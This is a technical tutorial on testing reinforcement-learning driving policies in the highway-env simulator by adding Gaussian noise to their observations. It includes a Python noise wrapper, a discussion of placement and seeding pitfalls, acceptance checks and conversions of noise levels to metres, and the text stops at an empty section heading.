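# Testing learned driving policies with Gaussian observation noise in simulators

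## Driving policies, their observations and the highway-env simulator

A driving policy is a function that turns an observation of the road into a driving action, such as braking or changing lanes. Researchers often train such policies by machine learning in a simulator, where a crash harms no one. The simulator gives the policy exact positions and speeds, which no real sensor can provide. To test how much a policy depends on this precision, researchers add small random errors to its observations, usually drawn from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and measure how much worse it drives.

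Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, ran such a test in highway-env, an open-source traffic simulator. One system they tested was Plan-R1, a planner trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) with rewards that a language model helped to shape. Each simulated drive lasted 20 seconds, with five decisions a second and fifteen observable vehicles in deliberately difficult traffic. With exact observations, Plan-R1 collided in 12.83% of drives. The researchers then added Gaussian errors whose standard deviation was a fixed share of each variable's standard deviation. The collision rate rose to 13.71% at a share of 2.5%, 15.42% at 5% and 19.87% at 10%.

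The collision rate of REINS, Cui and colleagues' own system, rose from 5.67% to 8.14% at the highest level. That is an increase of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for Plan-R1. The relative increases are closer, at 44% for REINS and 55% for Plan-R1.

### Policies, states and returns

The simulator holds a true state, which includes the exact position and speed of every vehicle. It uses this state to compute an observation, the list of numbers that the policy receives. The policy picks an action, and the simulator moves the traffic forward and scores the step with a single number, the reward. This cycle repeats from reset until the car crashes or time runs out. The whole drive is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return.

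During training, most algorithms maximise a discounted return, which Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) used γ = 0.8 for its highway policies, so a reward counted about a tenth as much if it came ten decisions later. Training this way gives a policy little incentive to avoid a collision that is still many decisions away.

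Reinforcement learning starts with a policy that acts more or less at random and adjusts it over thousands of decisions to favour actions that brought higher returns. Two algorithms are common in highway-env work. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) learns to estimate each available action's return, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, using drives by the latest version of the policy, and limits how far each update can move them.

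The training runs are short by the standards of human driving. The DQN policies in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* had 40,000 steps each, which is about eleven hours of driving at the simulator's usual rate of one decision a second. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) trained PPO policies for 100,000 steps, or about 28 hours. The first project repeated the training with three random seeds and the second with five, since each seed yields a different policy.

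### The highway-env simulator

Edouard Leurent published highway-env in 2018, and the Farama Foundation, which maintains open-source tools for reinforcement learning, now hosts its documentation. The foundation's *Environments* page describes ten tasks. Seven use discrete actions: highway driving, merging, a roundabout, an intersection, overtaking on a two-way road, reaching an exit and a U-turn. The other three, parking, racetrack driving and lane keeping, use continuous control.

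In the highway task, highway-v0, the policy controls one car, the ego vehicle, on a straight four-lane road with fifty others. According to *BXRL* (2026), which includes a port of the task, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model sets the other cars' acceleration, and a second one, MOBIL, determines when they change lanes. These cars respond to the ego vehicle, so a mistaken lane change alters the traffic that the policy sees next, which makes this a closed-loop test.

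The policy chooses among five high-level actions:

- LANE_LEFT and LANE_RIGHT move the target lane by one.
- FASTER and SLOWER move the target speed by one notch. The notches in the *BXRL* port are 20, 25 and 30 m/s.
- IDLE keeps both targets as they are.

Simple controllers inside the simulator then steer and accelerate the car. If the policy chooses an impossible action, such as moving left from the leftmost lane, the simulator treats it as IDLE, according to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page. Because the controllers use the true state, observation noise can make the policy choose the wrong lane but cannot make the car wobble within a lane.

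A policy in highway-env typically makes one decision per second, and the simulator computes about fifteen frames of motion between decisions, according to the Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A car at 25 m/s therefore travels 25 metres between observations. Testers can change the rate, and Cui and colleagues used five decisions per second. At that rate, the policy receives five noisy observations in the time the default allows for one, and has five chances to correct a mistake or make a new one.

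The reward favours speed and, more weakly, the right-hand lanes, and it penalises collisions. With the default weights in the Farama Foundation's source code, the reward for a step works out as

R = (1 + 0.4s + 0.1l − c) / 1.5

Here s runs from 0 at 20 m/s or less to 1 at 30 m/s, l runs from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost, and c is 1 if the car has crashed and 0 otherwise. A car off the road gets a reward of 0. The scaling keeps every reward between 0 and 1. According to the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page, this is because a policy that could receive negative rewards might learn to crash early to avoid more of them.

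Return in highway-env depends mostly on how long the car survives. An episode of highway-v0 lasts at most 40 seconds, so a perfect drive earns 40. A car that stays in the left lane at 20 m/s still earns 0.67 a step, or about 26.7 over the episode, while one that drives perfectly until it crashes at its twentieth decision earns about 19.3. In a noise test, a moderate fall in average return can therefore come from a few early crashes or from many slow but safe drives. A tester can tell these cases apart by reporting the collision rate and speed alongside the return.

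Returns from different variants are not directly comparable. Both the DQN and the PPO policies above were trained in highway-fast-v0, a lighter version with three lanes, twenty other vehicles and a 30-second limit, where the highest possible return is 30. Results can also differ between software versions. In July 2026 the maintainers fixed a fault that made other cars overlook neighbours on connected stretches of road and crash more often than they should. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026), the merge, roundabout and intersection tasks, among others, received new version numbers as a result, so a collision rate from merge-v0 is not a valid baseline for a noise test in merge-v1. The highway task, which has a single straight road, kept its version number.

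### What the policy observes

The default observation in highway-env is a table with one row for each vehicle and one column for each channel, meaning one kind of quantity. It has five rows and five columns. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, accordingly describe the input for highway-v0 as 25-dimensional. The Farama Foundation's *Observations* page prints a larger example, with fifteen rows and two extra channels for heading. Its first five rows and columns have the default layout, and after rounding they look like this:

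| Vehicle | presence | x | y | vx | vy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Vehicle 1 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Vehicle 2 | 1 | 0.39 | −0.08 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Vehicle 3 | 1 | 0.59 | −0.04 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Vehicle 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0 |

The x channel is position along the road, y is position across it, and vx and vy are the speeds in those directions. The ego vehicle's row holds its own position and speed, and the other rows are relative to it. The observation is normalised, meaning that the simulator has rescaled the values to run from −1 to 1, so they have no units. In this example, 1 stands for 100 metres in the position channels and 20 m/s in the speed channels, so Vehicle 1 is 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, 8 metres to its left and almost 3 m/s slower. The ego vehicle's x and vx both read 1.00 because the simulator clips values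 outside the range.

Unlike the other channels, the presence channel is binary, with 1 for a real vehicle and 0 for an empty row. When fewer vehicles are in view than the table has rows, the simulator fills the remaining rows with zeros. Without the presence channel, a policy could not tell an empty row from a car at zero distance and zero relative speed. Gaussian noise on presence would produce values such as 0.93 or −0.08, which do not correspond to anything on the road.

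The order of the rows also matters, because an ordinary neural network treats the same scene as a new situation when its vehicles are listed in a different order. The Farama Foundation's maintainers give this as a likely reason why policies using such networks end up reasonable but not optimal. Architectures that ignore the order avoid this problem.

Testers can swap the table for another kind of observation, and the same Gaussian noise then stands for a different physical fault:

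- An occupancy grid divides the area around the car into cells and lists channels such as presence and speed for each one. Noise changes the contents of a cell, but a vehicle's position is the cell itself, so small position errors need a different method.
- A grayscale image is a picture of the scene, often with several recent frames stacked together. Noise here is speckle on the pixels.
- The lidar-like observation splits the surroundings into angular sectors and gives, for each, the distance to the nearest object and its relative speed in that direction. Noise is a ranging error, much as in the kinematic table.
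- A time-to-collision grid marks, for several lanes and several speeds of the ego vehicle, in how many seconds a collision would come. Its entries are zeros and ones, and adding Gaussian noise to them has no obvious physical meaning.

### Gaussian noise and partial observability

Rodić adds a fresh random error to every number in the observation at every decision. With o for the exact observation and ô for the one that reaches the policy, the rule is

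ô = o + z, with z ~ N(0, σ²I)

The vector z has one entry for each number in the observation. N stands for the Gaussian, or normal, distribution, and the 0 means that the errors average zero. The noise level σ is the standard deviation, which sets the typical size of the errors. The identity matrix I means that all entries have the same σ and that their errors are independent.

About 68% of Gaussian errors fall within one standard deviation of zero, and about 95% within two. If the car ahead is 30 metres away and σ is 2 metres, roughly two readings in three will lie between 28 and 32 metres, and 19 in 20 between 26 and 34. Large errors are rare for any single number, but a policy receives many numbers. If noise is added to all 25 entries of the default table, an average of about one entry per decision will be off by more than two standard deviations. Over a full episode of 40 decisions, an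 average of two or three entries will be off by more than three standard deviations.

Noise also turns a fully observed problem into a partially observed one. In a fully observed problem, the policy sees the true state, so the current observation is all it needs to choose well. Wibowo and colleagues describe the general case with a probability p(o | s), the chance of receiving observation o when the true state is s. Noise spreads this probability over many observations. A reading of 30 metres may then come from a true gap of 27 or 33 metres, and the right action may differ between the two. Earlier readings now carry information that the latest one lacks, but a policy without memory, which sees only the current table, cannot use it.

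Highway-v0 is partially observed even without noise. The default observation table covers four of the fifty other vehicles and leaves out those behind. The simulator also gives each of the other drivers slightly different habits, which the observation does not include. Noise widens this existing gap between the observation and the true state. A policy that already keeps wide margins because its neighbours are unpredictable may have some tolerance for noise.

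Wibowo and colleagues divide the interaction into five components: the policy's observations, the starting conditions, the way the policy's choices become actions, the behaviour of the traffic and the reward. Observation noise alters only the first. The researchers argue that anyone who claims a policy is robust should name the component that the tester changed. For example, a policy that tolerates misread distances may still fail on a wet road.

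### Noise at test time and noise during training

Noise can be added to a policy's observations during both training and testing, or only during testing, after the policy has learned from clean observations. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, call the first setting "in-training" and the second "post-training".

*CoPark* (2026) trained a parking policy on exact observations, then tested it with its weights fixed and Gaussian noise added to the observed positions and headings of other vehicles. The noise raised the rate of collisions between vehicles from 2.4% to 5.6%. The rate of collisions with static objects stayed between 1.7% and 2.2%, because the policy steered around those objects using a plan based on the map, which the noise did not affect. An average over all collisions would have obscured this difference.

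Training with noise is an old idea in this field. The highway lane-change study *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) already covered training and testing at noise levels of 0%, 5% and 15%. Rodić trained some policies with noise and some without, then ran all of them through the same noisy test. Such a comparison needs both the training and test noise levels, but Rodić's thesis gives two different values for the training level, 0.1 and 0.2. A good score from a policy trained with noise shows that the training worked for that kind of error, but not how the policy would handle kinds of error absent from its training, which are the usual worry when moving from simulation to the road.

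That worry is the main reason for running the test. According to *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), an autonomous driving agent must show robustness to sensor noise before real-world deployment. Its experiment added Gaussian noise to simulated lidar input and ran the agents through 500 scenarios at each noise level. The test also takes little work, since it needs no new training and varies only one number. Rodić chose Gaussian noise because it "closely models real sensor error". It closely resembles a metre of jitter in a distance reading, but not a sensor's complete failure to detect a car.

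## Building the noise wrapper and placing it in the pipeline

A self-driving car turns sensor signals into driving decisions in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) produce the raw signals. Detection software turns these into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Other code then selects the relevant objects and rescales their values into a feature vector, the set of numbers that the policy receives. A tester can add noise at any of these stages, and the choice of stage determines which errors the test can produce.

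| Where the noise goes | What the test covers | What it skips |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor signal | Detection, object selection and the policy | Faults that the simulated sensor does not model |
| Object list | Object selection, rescaling and the policy | The way detection errors arise |
| Feature vector | The policy alone | Everything before the policy |

Adding noise to the raw signal gives the most complete test. The noise can make a detector misplace a car, miss it or report one that is not there, so the errors that reach the policy may not be Gaussian even if the original noise was. The test needs a 3D simulator and a working detector, and after a crash the tester has to work out whether the detector or the policy failed.

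Noise in the feature vector is the easiest to add, and Rodić's rule from the previous section works this way. It comes after the simulator has already selected and sorted the vehicles. According to the Farama Foundation's current source code, highway-env builds its default table in this order:

1. It enters the ego vehicle.
2. It finds up to four nearby vehicles and sorts them by distance.
3. It rescales the position and speed channels and clips them to the range −1 to 1.
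4. It fills any remaining rows with zeros.

All four steps use exact data, so noise added later cannot change which vehicles are in the table or the order of the rows. Suppose two cars are 30 and 31 metres ahead in different lanes, and σ is 2 metres. A system that sorted the cars by their noisy distances would list them in the wrong order at about 36% of decisions. Adding the noise to the feature vector instead keeps the order correct, so the test leaves out row swaps, which ordinary neural networks handle badly.

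A tester can approximate object-list noise in highway-env without editing the simulator. Setting `normalize` to False gives a table in metres and metres per second, and raising `vehicles_count` from 5 to, say, 15 adds rows for more vehicles. A wrapper can then add the noise, re-sort the vehicles, keep the nearest four, and rescale and clip the values itself. It can also delete a row to simulate a missed object or insert one to simulate a ghost object.

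For a policy that drives directly from images, the raw signal is also the feature vector, because the network does its own detection.

### Noise settings built into simulators

Some simulators have built-in settings for noise in the raw sensor signal. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists them for lidar, satellite positioning (GNSS) and the inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. TIER IV, a self-driving software company, documents lidar noise for its simulator AWSIM. Huawei's *Source code for smarts.core.lidar_sensor_params* (2020) defines two lidar presets for SMARTS, a simulator for research on multiple learning agents in traffic. MetaDrive's *Observation* page describes a simulated lidar but no noise setting for it.

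| Simulator | What the lidar noise changes | Default σ | Other lidar faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Distance | 0 | Random loss of points, on by default |
| AWSIM (TIER IV) | Distance and beam angle | 0.02 m and 0.057° | Masks that block part of the view, off by default |
| SMARTS (Huawei) | Not stated | 0.078, no unit given | None in the presets |
| MetaDrive | No setting described | – | – |

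The simulators' default settings degrade sensor readings to different degrees. In CARLA, the lidar's σ is 0, but the sensor randomly drops 45% of its points, and a second rule drops some points with weak returns. To get complete readings, a tester has to set both drop-off rates to zero. AWSIM adds Gaussian noise unless the tester turns it off. If SMARTS's default σ is in metres, it is about four times AWSIM's.

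CARLA moves each point along its laser ray but leaves the ray's direction unchanged. AWSIM also tilts the ray before tracing it, which shifts the ray by about 5 centimetres at 50 metres. A ray that would have just hit the edge of a car can then miss it and return a point from whatever is behind.

CARLA's GNSS settings include a standard deviation and a constant bias for latitude, longitude and altitude, but CARLA gives no units for them. If the latitude setting is in degrees, a value of 0.00001 is about 1.1 metres and a value of 1 is about 111 kilometres. The IMU settings include a standard deviation for acceleration and rotation, but a bias only for rotation. CARLA lists a random seed for GNSS and IMU noise but not for lidar noise, and it lists no noise setting for radar. A system that combines lidar and radar would still get exact radar readings, which could hide much of the effect of the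 lidar noise.

Noise with the same σ has a different effect on the raw signal than on the feature vector. If 100 laser points hit the back of a car and each has an independent error of 2 centimetres, the error of their average is only 2 millimetres. Noise of this size barely changes the estimated position of a nearby car. Lost points are a bigger problem for distant cars, which may return only a handful.

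MetaDrive's *Configuration* page does not describe lidar noise either, but the installed version may still have a setting for it. `MetaDriveEnv.default_config()` returns the full list of settings. A tester can also put a noise wrapper around MetaDrive. MetaDrive's default observation has 259 numbers, of which 240 are laser readings and the rest describe the car and its route. Adding noise with a single σ to the whole vector would disturb the steering angle and the route information as well as the lidar readings.

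### The wrapper code

Highway-env uses Gymnasium, a standard interface between simulators and learning algorithms. Calling `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. Calling `step` carries out an action and returns the next observation, the reward, two flags that mark the end of an episode and an `info` dictionary of extra information. The Farama Foundation's *Wrappers* page describes a wrapper as a layer around the simulator that has the same interface and can change what passes through it without changing the simulator's code.

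The following wrapper adds independent Gaussian noise:

```python
import copy
import gymnasium as gym
import highway_env                      # makes the driving tasks available
import numpy as np

class GaussianNoise(gym.Wrapper):
    def __init__(self, env, sigma, noise_seed=0, presence=None):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.sigma = sigma              # number, array, or dict/tuple of these
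        self.presence = presence        # index of the presence column, if any
        self.noise_seed = noise_seed
        self.rng = np.random.default_rng(noise_seed)  # not self.np_random

    def reset(self, *, seed=None, options=None):
        obs, info = self.env.reset(seed=seed, options=options)
        if seed is not None:            # same seeds give the same noise
            self.rng = np.random.default_rng([self.noise_seed, seed])
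        return self._disturb(obs, info)

    def step(self, action):
        obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
        obs, info = self._disturb(obs, info)
        return obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info

    def _disturb(self, obs, info):
        info["clean_obs"] = copy.deepcopy(obs)        # log the exact values
        return self._add(obs, self.sigma), info

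    def _add(self, obs, sigma):
        if isinstance(obs, dict):
            return {k: self._add(v, sigma.get(k, 0)) for k, v in obs.items()}
        if isinstance(obs, tuple):
            return tuple(self._add(v, s)
                         for v, s in zip(obs, sigma, strict=True))
        z = sigma * self.rng.standard_normal(obs.shape)
        if self.presence is not None:
            z[obs[:, self.presence] == 0] = 0         # keep empty rows empty
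        if obs.dtype == np.uint8:                     # image with values 0-255
            return np.clip(np.rint(obs + z), 0, 255).astype(np.uint8)
        return (obs + z).astype(obs.dtype)            # new array, same type
```

For the default table, the tester gives one σ per channel:

```python
sigma = np.array([0, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01])   # presence, x, y, vx, vy
env = GaussianNoise(gym.make("highway-v0"), sigma, noise_seed=1, presence=0)
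```

NumPy applies the five values to every row. A table of σ values with the same shape as the observation also works. For example, zeros in its first row would keep the ego vehicle's own readings exact. The values above only illustrate the format, and a real test should derive its σ values from errors in metres and metres per second.

The code adds noise to the observations from both `reset` and `step`. If a wrapper adds noise only in `step`, the policy chooses its first action in each episode from a noise-free observation.

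The line that adds the noise creates a new array, because the shorter `obs += z` would modify the existing one, which the simulator may still be using. For example, highway-env's `AttributesObservation` returns the simulator's own variables, so modifying them in place could change the true state and move the car.

Images need rounding and clipping because their pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Without clipping, a white pixel with a small positive error can wrap around to almost black. Rounding also removes most noise with a σ far below one grey level.

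In tasks with several controlled cars, the observation is a tuple with one table per car. The tester supplies one σ entry per car, and `strict=True` raises an error if the number of entries differs from the number of cars.

ADIN Lab's *Source code for objectrl.utils.environment.noisy_wrappers* (2025), part of the reinforcement learning codebase ObjectRL, provides a simpler published wrapper. It handles arrays and dictionaries and applies the same σ to every number, 0.1 by default, so in highway-env it would also add noise to the presence channel. It rejects tuples, converts integer images to decimals and does not keep the noise-free observation.

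Gymnasium also expects every observation to fit a declared space, which gives its shape and limits. According to the Farama Foundation's *Observation Wrappers* page, a wrapper that changes observations must either stay within that space or declare a new one. Highway-env's table has no declared limits, so any noisy value is valid. The normalised lidar-like observation has limits of −1 and 1, and an empty sector reads exactly 1, so noise would push about half of the readings from empty sectors above the limit. Gymnasium's automatic checker will not catch these readings, because `gym.make` places the checker inside the noise wrapper, where the observation is still clean.

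### Rewards and performance measures

The wrapper returns the reward and the end-of-episode flags unchanged. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract*, which defines the basic step for all tasks, computes the observation, the reward and the flags separately, so noise added outside the simulator reaches only the observation. The tester should take the car's true speed and whether it has crashed from the `info` dictionary, because an average speed calculated from noisy observations would include the noise.

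Adding noise inside the simulator can break this separation. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.parking_env*, the parking task makes separate calls to its observation function to compute the reward and to check whether the car has parked successfully. With the default weights, a car that is otherwise perfectly placed can be up to 1.44 metres off in the x direction and still succeed. If a tester edited the observation function to add noise with a σ of 1 metre, a perfectly parked car would fail the check about 15% of the time because of the error in x alone.

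The parking task has another trap. Its observation is a dictionary with three entries: `observation`, `achieved_goal` (where the car is now) and `desired_goal` (where it should park). In highway-env, the first two contain the same numbers. If the tester adds noise to `observation` only, a policy that reads the whole dictionary still gets the exact position from `achieved_goal`. Separate noise in each entry is also wrong, because the policy could average the two readings and reduce the noise by about 30%. At test time, the simplest solution is to disturb `observation` and copy the result:

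```python
noisy["achieved_goal"] = noisy["observation"].copy()
```

When training with hindsight experience replay, the `achieved_goal` entry must stay exact, and the policy network has to ignore it. The method learns from failed attempts by treating the place the car reached as the goal, and it recomputes the reward from `achieved_goal`.

### Random generators and traffic

According to the Farama Foundation, the `np_random` attribute of every Gymnasium wrapper points to the simulator's own random generator. Drawing noise from it therefore changes the random numbers that the simulator gets next.

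In highway-v0, the simulator uses its random number generator mainly at reset, to place the other cars and vary how they drive. Drawing noise from the same generator in one episode changes the traffic in the next, unless the tester gives every episode its own seed. How much the traffic changes depends on how many decisions the policy made in the earlier episode.

In the intersection task, drawing noise from the simulator's random generator would change which cars arrive during the drive. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env*, the simulator makes a random draw after every decision and tries to add a car with a probability of 60%. More draws set the new car's route, position and speed. An observation table with shuffled rows has a similar problem in any task, because the simulator draws a new row order for every observation.

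This fault does not make the traffic harder or easier on average, so it should not bias a collision rate over many episodes. But it changes the traffic between a drive with noise and the same drive without it, so the two can't be compared as a pair. Paired comparisons need fewer episodes, which is a good reason to keep the generators separate.

ObjectRL's wrapper draws its noise from NumPy's global random generator rather than the simulator's, and other code in the program can use the global generator too. Passing a seed to `reset` does not seed that generator, so two runs with the same seed can have the same traffic but different noise. The wrapper above has its own generator and reseeds it from the noise seed and the episode seed. Runs that differ only in σ therefore use the same random numbers at each decision, scaled by σ, until the episode ends.

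The intersection task can also change the traffic in other tasks, regardless of noise. At the start of each episode, it changes the default settings of the rule-based driver class, which other tasks in the same Python process also use. For example, it raises the drivers' comfortable acceleration from 3 to 6 m/s² and shortens their target gap to the car ahead. A highway-v0 test run after an intersection test can therefore have different traffic from one run before it, even with the same seed. Running each task in its own process avoids the problem.

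### Frame stacking and normalisation

Many policies receive the last few observations together, so that they can detect motion. Gymnasium's `FrameStackObservation` wrapper does this by keeping the latest observations in a rolling stack, according to the Farama Foundation's *List of Wrappers*. The noise wrapper belongs inside it:

```python
from gymnasium.wrappers import FrameStackObservation

env = FrameStackObservation(GaussianNoise(base_env, sigma), stack_size=4)
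```

When the noise wrapper comes before frame stacking, each observation gets its error once and keeps it for as long as it stays in the stack. If the order is reversed, the wrapper draws new errors for all four observations at every decision. Checking σ will not reveal this mistake, because each stack is equally noisy either way. But a large error that should influence four decisions in a row now influences only one, which usually makes the test easier. A policy with memory could even average the four versions of the same observation and halve the noise.

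Highway-env's grayscale observation stacks frames inside the simulator, so any wrapper outside it has this fault. The tester can set the simulator's `stack_size` to 1 and stack the frames after adding noise, with a reshape if the network needs one. Adding the noise in place would be worse, because the simulator reuses the returned images to build the next stack, so old frames would get more noise at each decision. In a stack of four, the oldest frame would have noise added four times, which gives twice the intended σ, apart from rounding and clipping.

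A running normaliser rescales each channel using the average and spread of the values it has received so far. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.05, the normaliser multiplies its values by 20. Noise with a σ of 0.05 reaches the policy as 1.0 if the tester adds it before the normaliser, and as 0.05 if the tester adds it afterwards. Adding the noise before the normaliser keeps σ in the simulator's units, while adding it afterwards makes σ a fraction of each channel's standard deviation, much like the noise levels in Cui and colleagues' experiment. Both are valid tests, but their noise levels are not comparable.

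If the normaliser keeps updating during the test, noise increases the spread it measures, so it gradually shrinks all the values, including the real differences between vehicles. When σ equals a channel's standard deviation, those differences eventually shrink to about 71% of their former size. The tester should load the normaliser's statistics from training and stop the updates before the first test episode.

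### Clipping and empty rows

Highway-env clips its table before the wrapper adds any noise. The ego vehicle's x channel shows why this matters. Its position along the road soon exceeds the normalised range, so the channel reads exactly 1 for most of a highway drive. The effect of noise then depends on where the clipping happens:

- If the noise comes before the clipping, the channel usually still reads 1.
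- If the noise comes after the clipping, the channel varies around 1, and about half the readings are higher than any value the policy met in training.
- If the tester clips the noisy value again, half the errors disappear and the rest are all negative. The average error is about −0.4σ, and the standard deviation falls to 0.58σ.

Clipping after adding the noise is closest to a real system, where errors arise in the sensor before rescaling. To reproduce this order, the tester can turn off the simulator's normalisation, add the noise in physical units, and then rescale and clip. If the noise has to be added to the finished table, setting σ to 0 for the ego vehicle's x avoids the problem for that channel. Other vehicles' values can also reach the limits, but much less often with the default ranges.

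Empty rows are a more serious problem, because only the 0 in the presence channel distinguishes them from a car at the ego vehicle's own position and speed. If noise changes an empty row's presence to 0.04, x to 0.01 and y to −0.02, the policy receives a row that resembles a car almost on top of its own. It may brake or change lanes for no reason, and its score then partly reflects an impossible input.

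The `presence` line in the wrapper prevents this by setting the noise to zero in every empty row. Because σ is also 0 for the presence channel, the noise never changes the number of vehicles shown in the table, so missed objects and ghost objects need a separate test.

Other observation types have similar problems. The default occupancy grid has 121 cells, most of them usually empty, and noise in the presence channel makes each empty cell look as if it holds a faint vehicle. In the lidar-like observation, an empty sector reads as the maximum range of 60 metres. Noise with a σ of 3 metres would make about half the empty sectors appear to contain an object just inside that range.

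### Controllers and neighbours without noise

Some parts of the simulation use exact data whatever the wrapper does, including the low-level controllers in highway-v0. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller*, the steering depends on the car's true position, heading and speed. The acceleration is

a = (v_target − v) / 0.6

where v is the true speed and 0.6 is a time constant in seconds. The speed actions use the true state too. For FASTER, the simulator finds the notch closest to the car's actual speed and sets the target one notch higher, so a policy that misreads its own speed cannot ask for a sudden jump from 20 to 30 m/s.

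This protection applies to tasks with high-level actions. In the parking task, the policy sets steering and acceleration directly, five times a second, so noise can make the car swerve or jerk. The same σ may therefore have very different effects in parking and on the highway.

The surrounding drivers have exact data in both kinds of task. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* shows that they calculate their acceleration from true gaps and speeds. Before changing lanes, they check that the car behind them in the new lane would not have to brake harder than 2 m/s². These calculations include the ego vehicle, so if it cuts in front of another car by mistake, the other driver responds at once and can brake at up to 6 m/s².

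A collision rate from this test therefore describes one car with noisy observations among drivers who always know where it is. Those drivers can brake to avoid some of the collisions that the noise would otherwise cause, so the same policy could crash more often at the same σ if they were less attentive.

### Acceptance checks

Before running the full test, the tester should confirm that the wrapper with σ = 0 gives exactly the same drives as the simulator without it. EnvPool, a library that runs many simulators in parallel, sets a similar standard for its version of highway-env. Two copies with the same seed must match bit for bit in their observations, rewards, flags and `info`. For the noise wrapper, the check can look like this:

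```python
def record(env, policy, episodes=20):
    log = []
    for i in range(episodes):
        obs, info = env.reset(seed=7 if i == 0 else None)
        log.append((obs, 0.0, False, info["speed"]))
        over = False
        while not over:
            obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(policy(obs))
            log.append((obs, reward, terminated, info["speed"]))
            over = terminated or truncated
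    return log

clean = record(gym.make("highway-v0"), policy)
zero = record(GaussianNoise(gym.make("highway-v0"), np.zeros(5), presence=0),
              policy)
assert len(clean) == len(zero)
assert all(np.array_equal(a[0], b[0]) and a[1:] == b[1:]
           for a, b in zip(clean, zero))
```

The code deliberately sets a seed only for the first episode. If the wrapper drew its noise from the simulator's generator, the first highway drive would still match, and the difference would appear only in the second. The wrapper should also make its random draws when σ is 0, because skipping them would hide this fault.

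The policy must also be deterministic during this check. A DQN policy usually is once the tester turns off random exploration. A PPO policy often samples its actions, so the tester should make it take the most probable one each time. A tester who compares the `info` dictionaries should leave out the action recorded at reset, because highway-env chooses it at random and the seed passed to `reset` does not control it.

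To check that the noise has the intended size, the tester also subtracts `clean_obs` from the noisy observation and calculates the standard deviation of the differences for each channel, leaving out empty rows. With n independent errors, the relative uncertainty of this estimate is about 1/√(2n). Fifty full highway episodes give up to 10,000 errors per channel, for which the uncertainty is about 0.7%. A result more than 2% from the intended σ then probably means a fault.

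Using a different σ for each channel in this check also reveals mistakes in the column order. The average error should be close to zero, and if the noise is independent, consecutive errors should be nearly uncorrelated. If the standard deviation is too low, the cause is often clipping or empty rows the tester forgot to exclude.

Software that runs several simulators at once can distort these numbers. It often resets a finished episode automatically and returns the first observation of the new episode with the `info` from the old one. The difference between the two does not measure the noise, so the tester should exclude those steps.

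## Choosing which channels to disturb and by how much

A noise level of σ = 0.1 on a normalised observation can represent a small sensor error or an unrealistically large one, depending on the range used to normalise it. Readers need these ranges to convert the noise to metres or metres per second, but most reports omit them.

### Converting σ to physical units

By default, the Farama Foundation's source code maps these ranges onto −1 to 1:

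- x runs from −5 to +5 times the maximum speed, with the result read in metres.
- y runs from minus to plus one lane width times the number of lanes.
- vx and vy run from −2 to +2 times the maximum speed.

The maximum speed is 40 m/s, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*, and lanes are 4 metres wide. On the four-lane road of highway-v0, the ranges are therefore ±200 m, ±16 m and ±80 m/s. The conversion is

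σ_physical = σ_normalised × h

where h is half the width of the range: 200 m for x, 16 m for y and 80 m/s for the speeds. With other settings, the same σ = 0.1 gives very different errors:

| Observation | Error in x | Error in y | Error in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| highway-v0, default ranges | 20 m | 1.6 m | 8 m/s |
| highway-fast-v0, default ranges (three lanes) | 20 m | 1.2 m | 8 m/s |
| Ranges in the documentation's example | 10 m | 10 m | 2 m/s |
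| Lidar-like observation, default range | 6 m (distance) | – | 6 m/s |
| Normalisation turned off | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s |

If Rodić's policies used the default ranges of highway-fast-v0, the two noise levels used in training in the thesis, 0.1 and 0.2, correspond to 20 and 40 metres in x.

The range for y also depends on the road. The simulator sets it at the first observation by counting the lanes beside the ego vehicle, then keeps it fixed. On a single-lane road, σ = 0.1 in y is only 0.4 metres.

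Testers can set their own ranges with `features_range`, but the simulator then rescales only the channels in that dictionary. If a tester lists only x, y stays in metres and the speeds stay in metres per second. The test has to use the same ranges as the training, because the policy was trained on values at that scale.

### What σ = 0.1 does to one car

Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, in the same lane and 3 m/s slower. With σ = 0.1 and the default ranges of highway-v0:

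- The car appears to be behind the ego vehicle in about 7% of readings, because an error of −30 metres is only 1.5 standard deviations.
- It appears closer to the centre of another lane in about 21% of readings, because half a lane is 2 metres and σ is 1.6.
- It appears faster than the ego vehicle in about 35% of readings.

All three readings point the right way in only about 48% of decisions. If the true gap stays at 30 metres for ten decisions, the car has a 50% chance of appearing behind the ego vehicle at least once. A policy that accelerates at that moment is responding sensibly to its input.

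At σ = 0.01, the errors are 2 metres, 0.16 metres and 0.8 m/s, and each of the three mistakes happens in fewer than 1 in 5,000 readings. A test with levels of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would therefore skip the whole range in which the scene is degraded but still readable.

### Which channels to disturb

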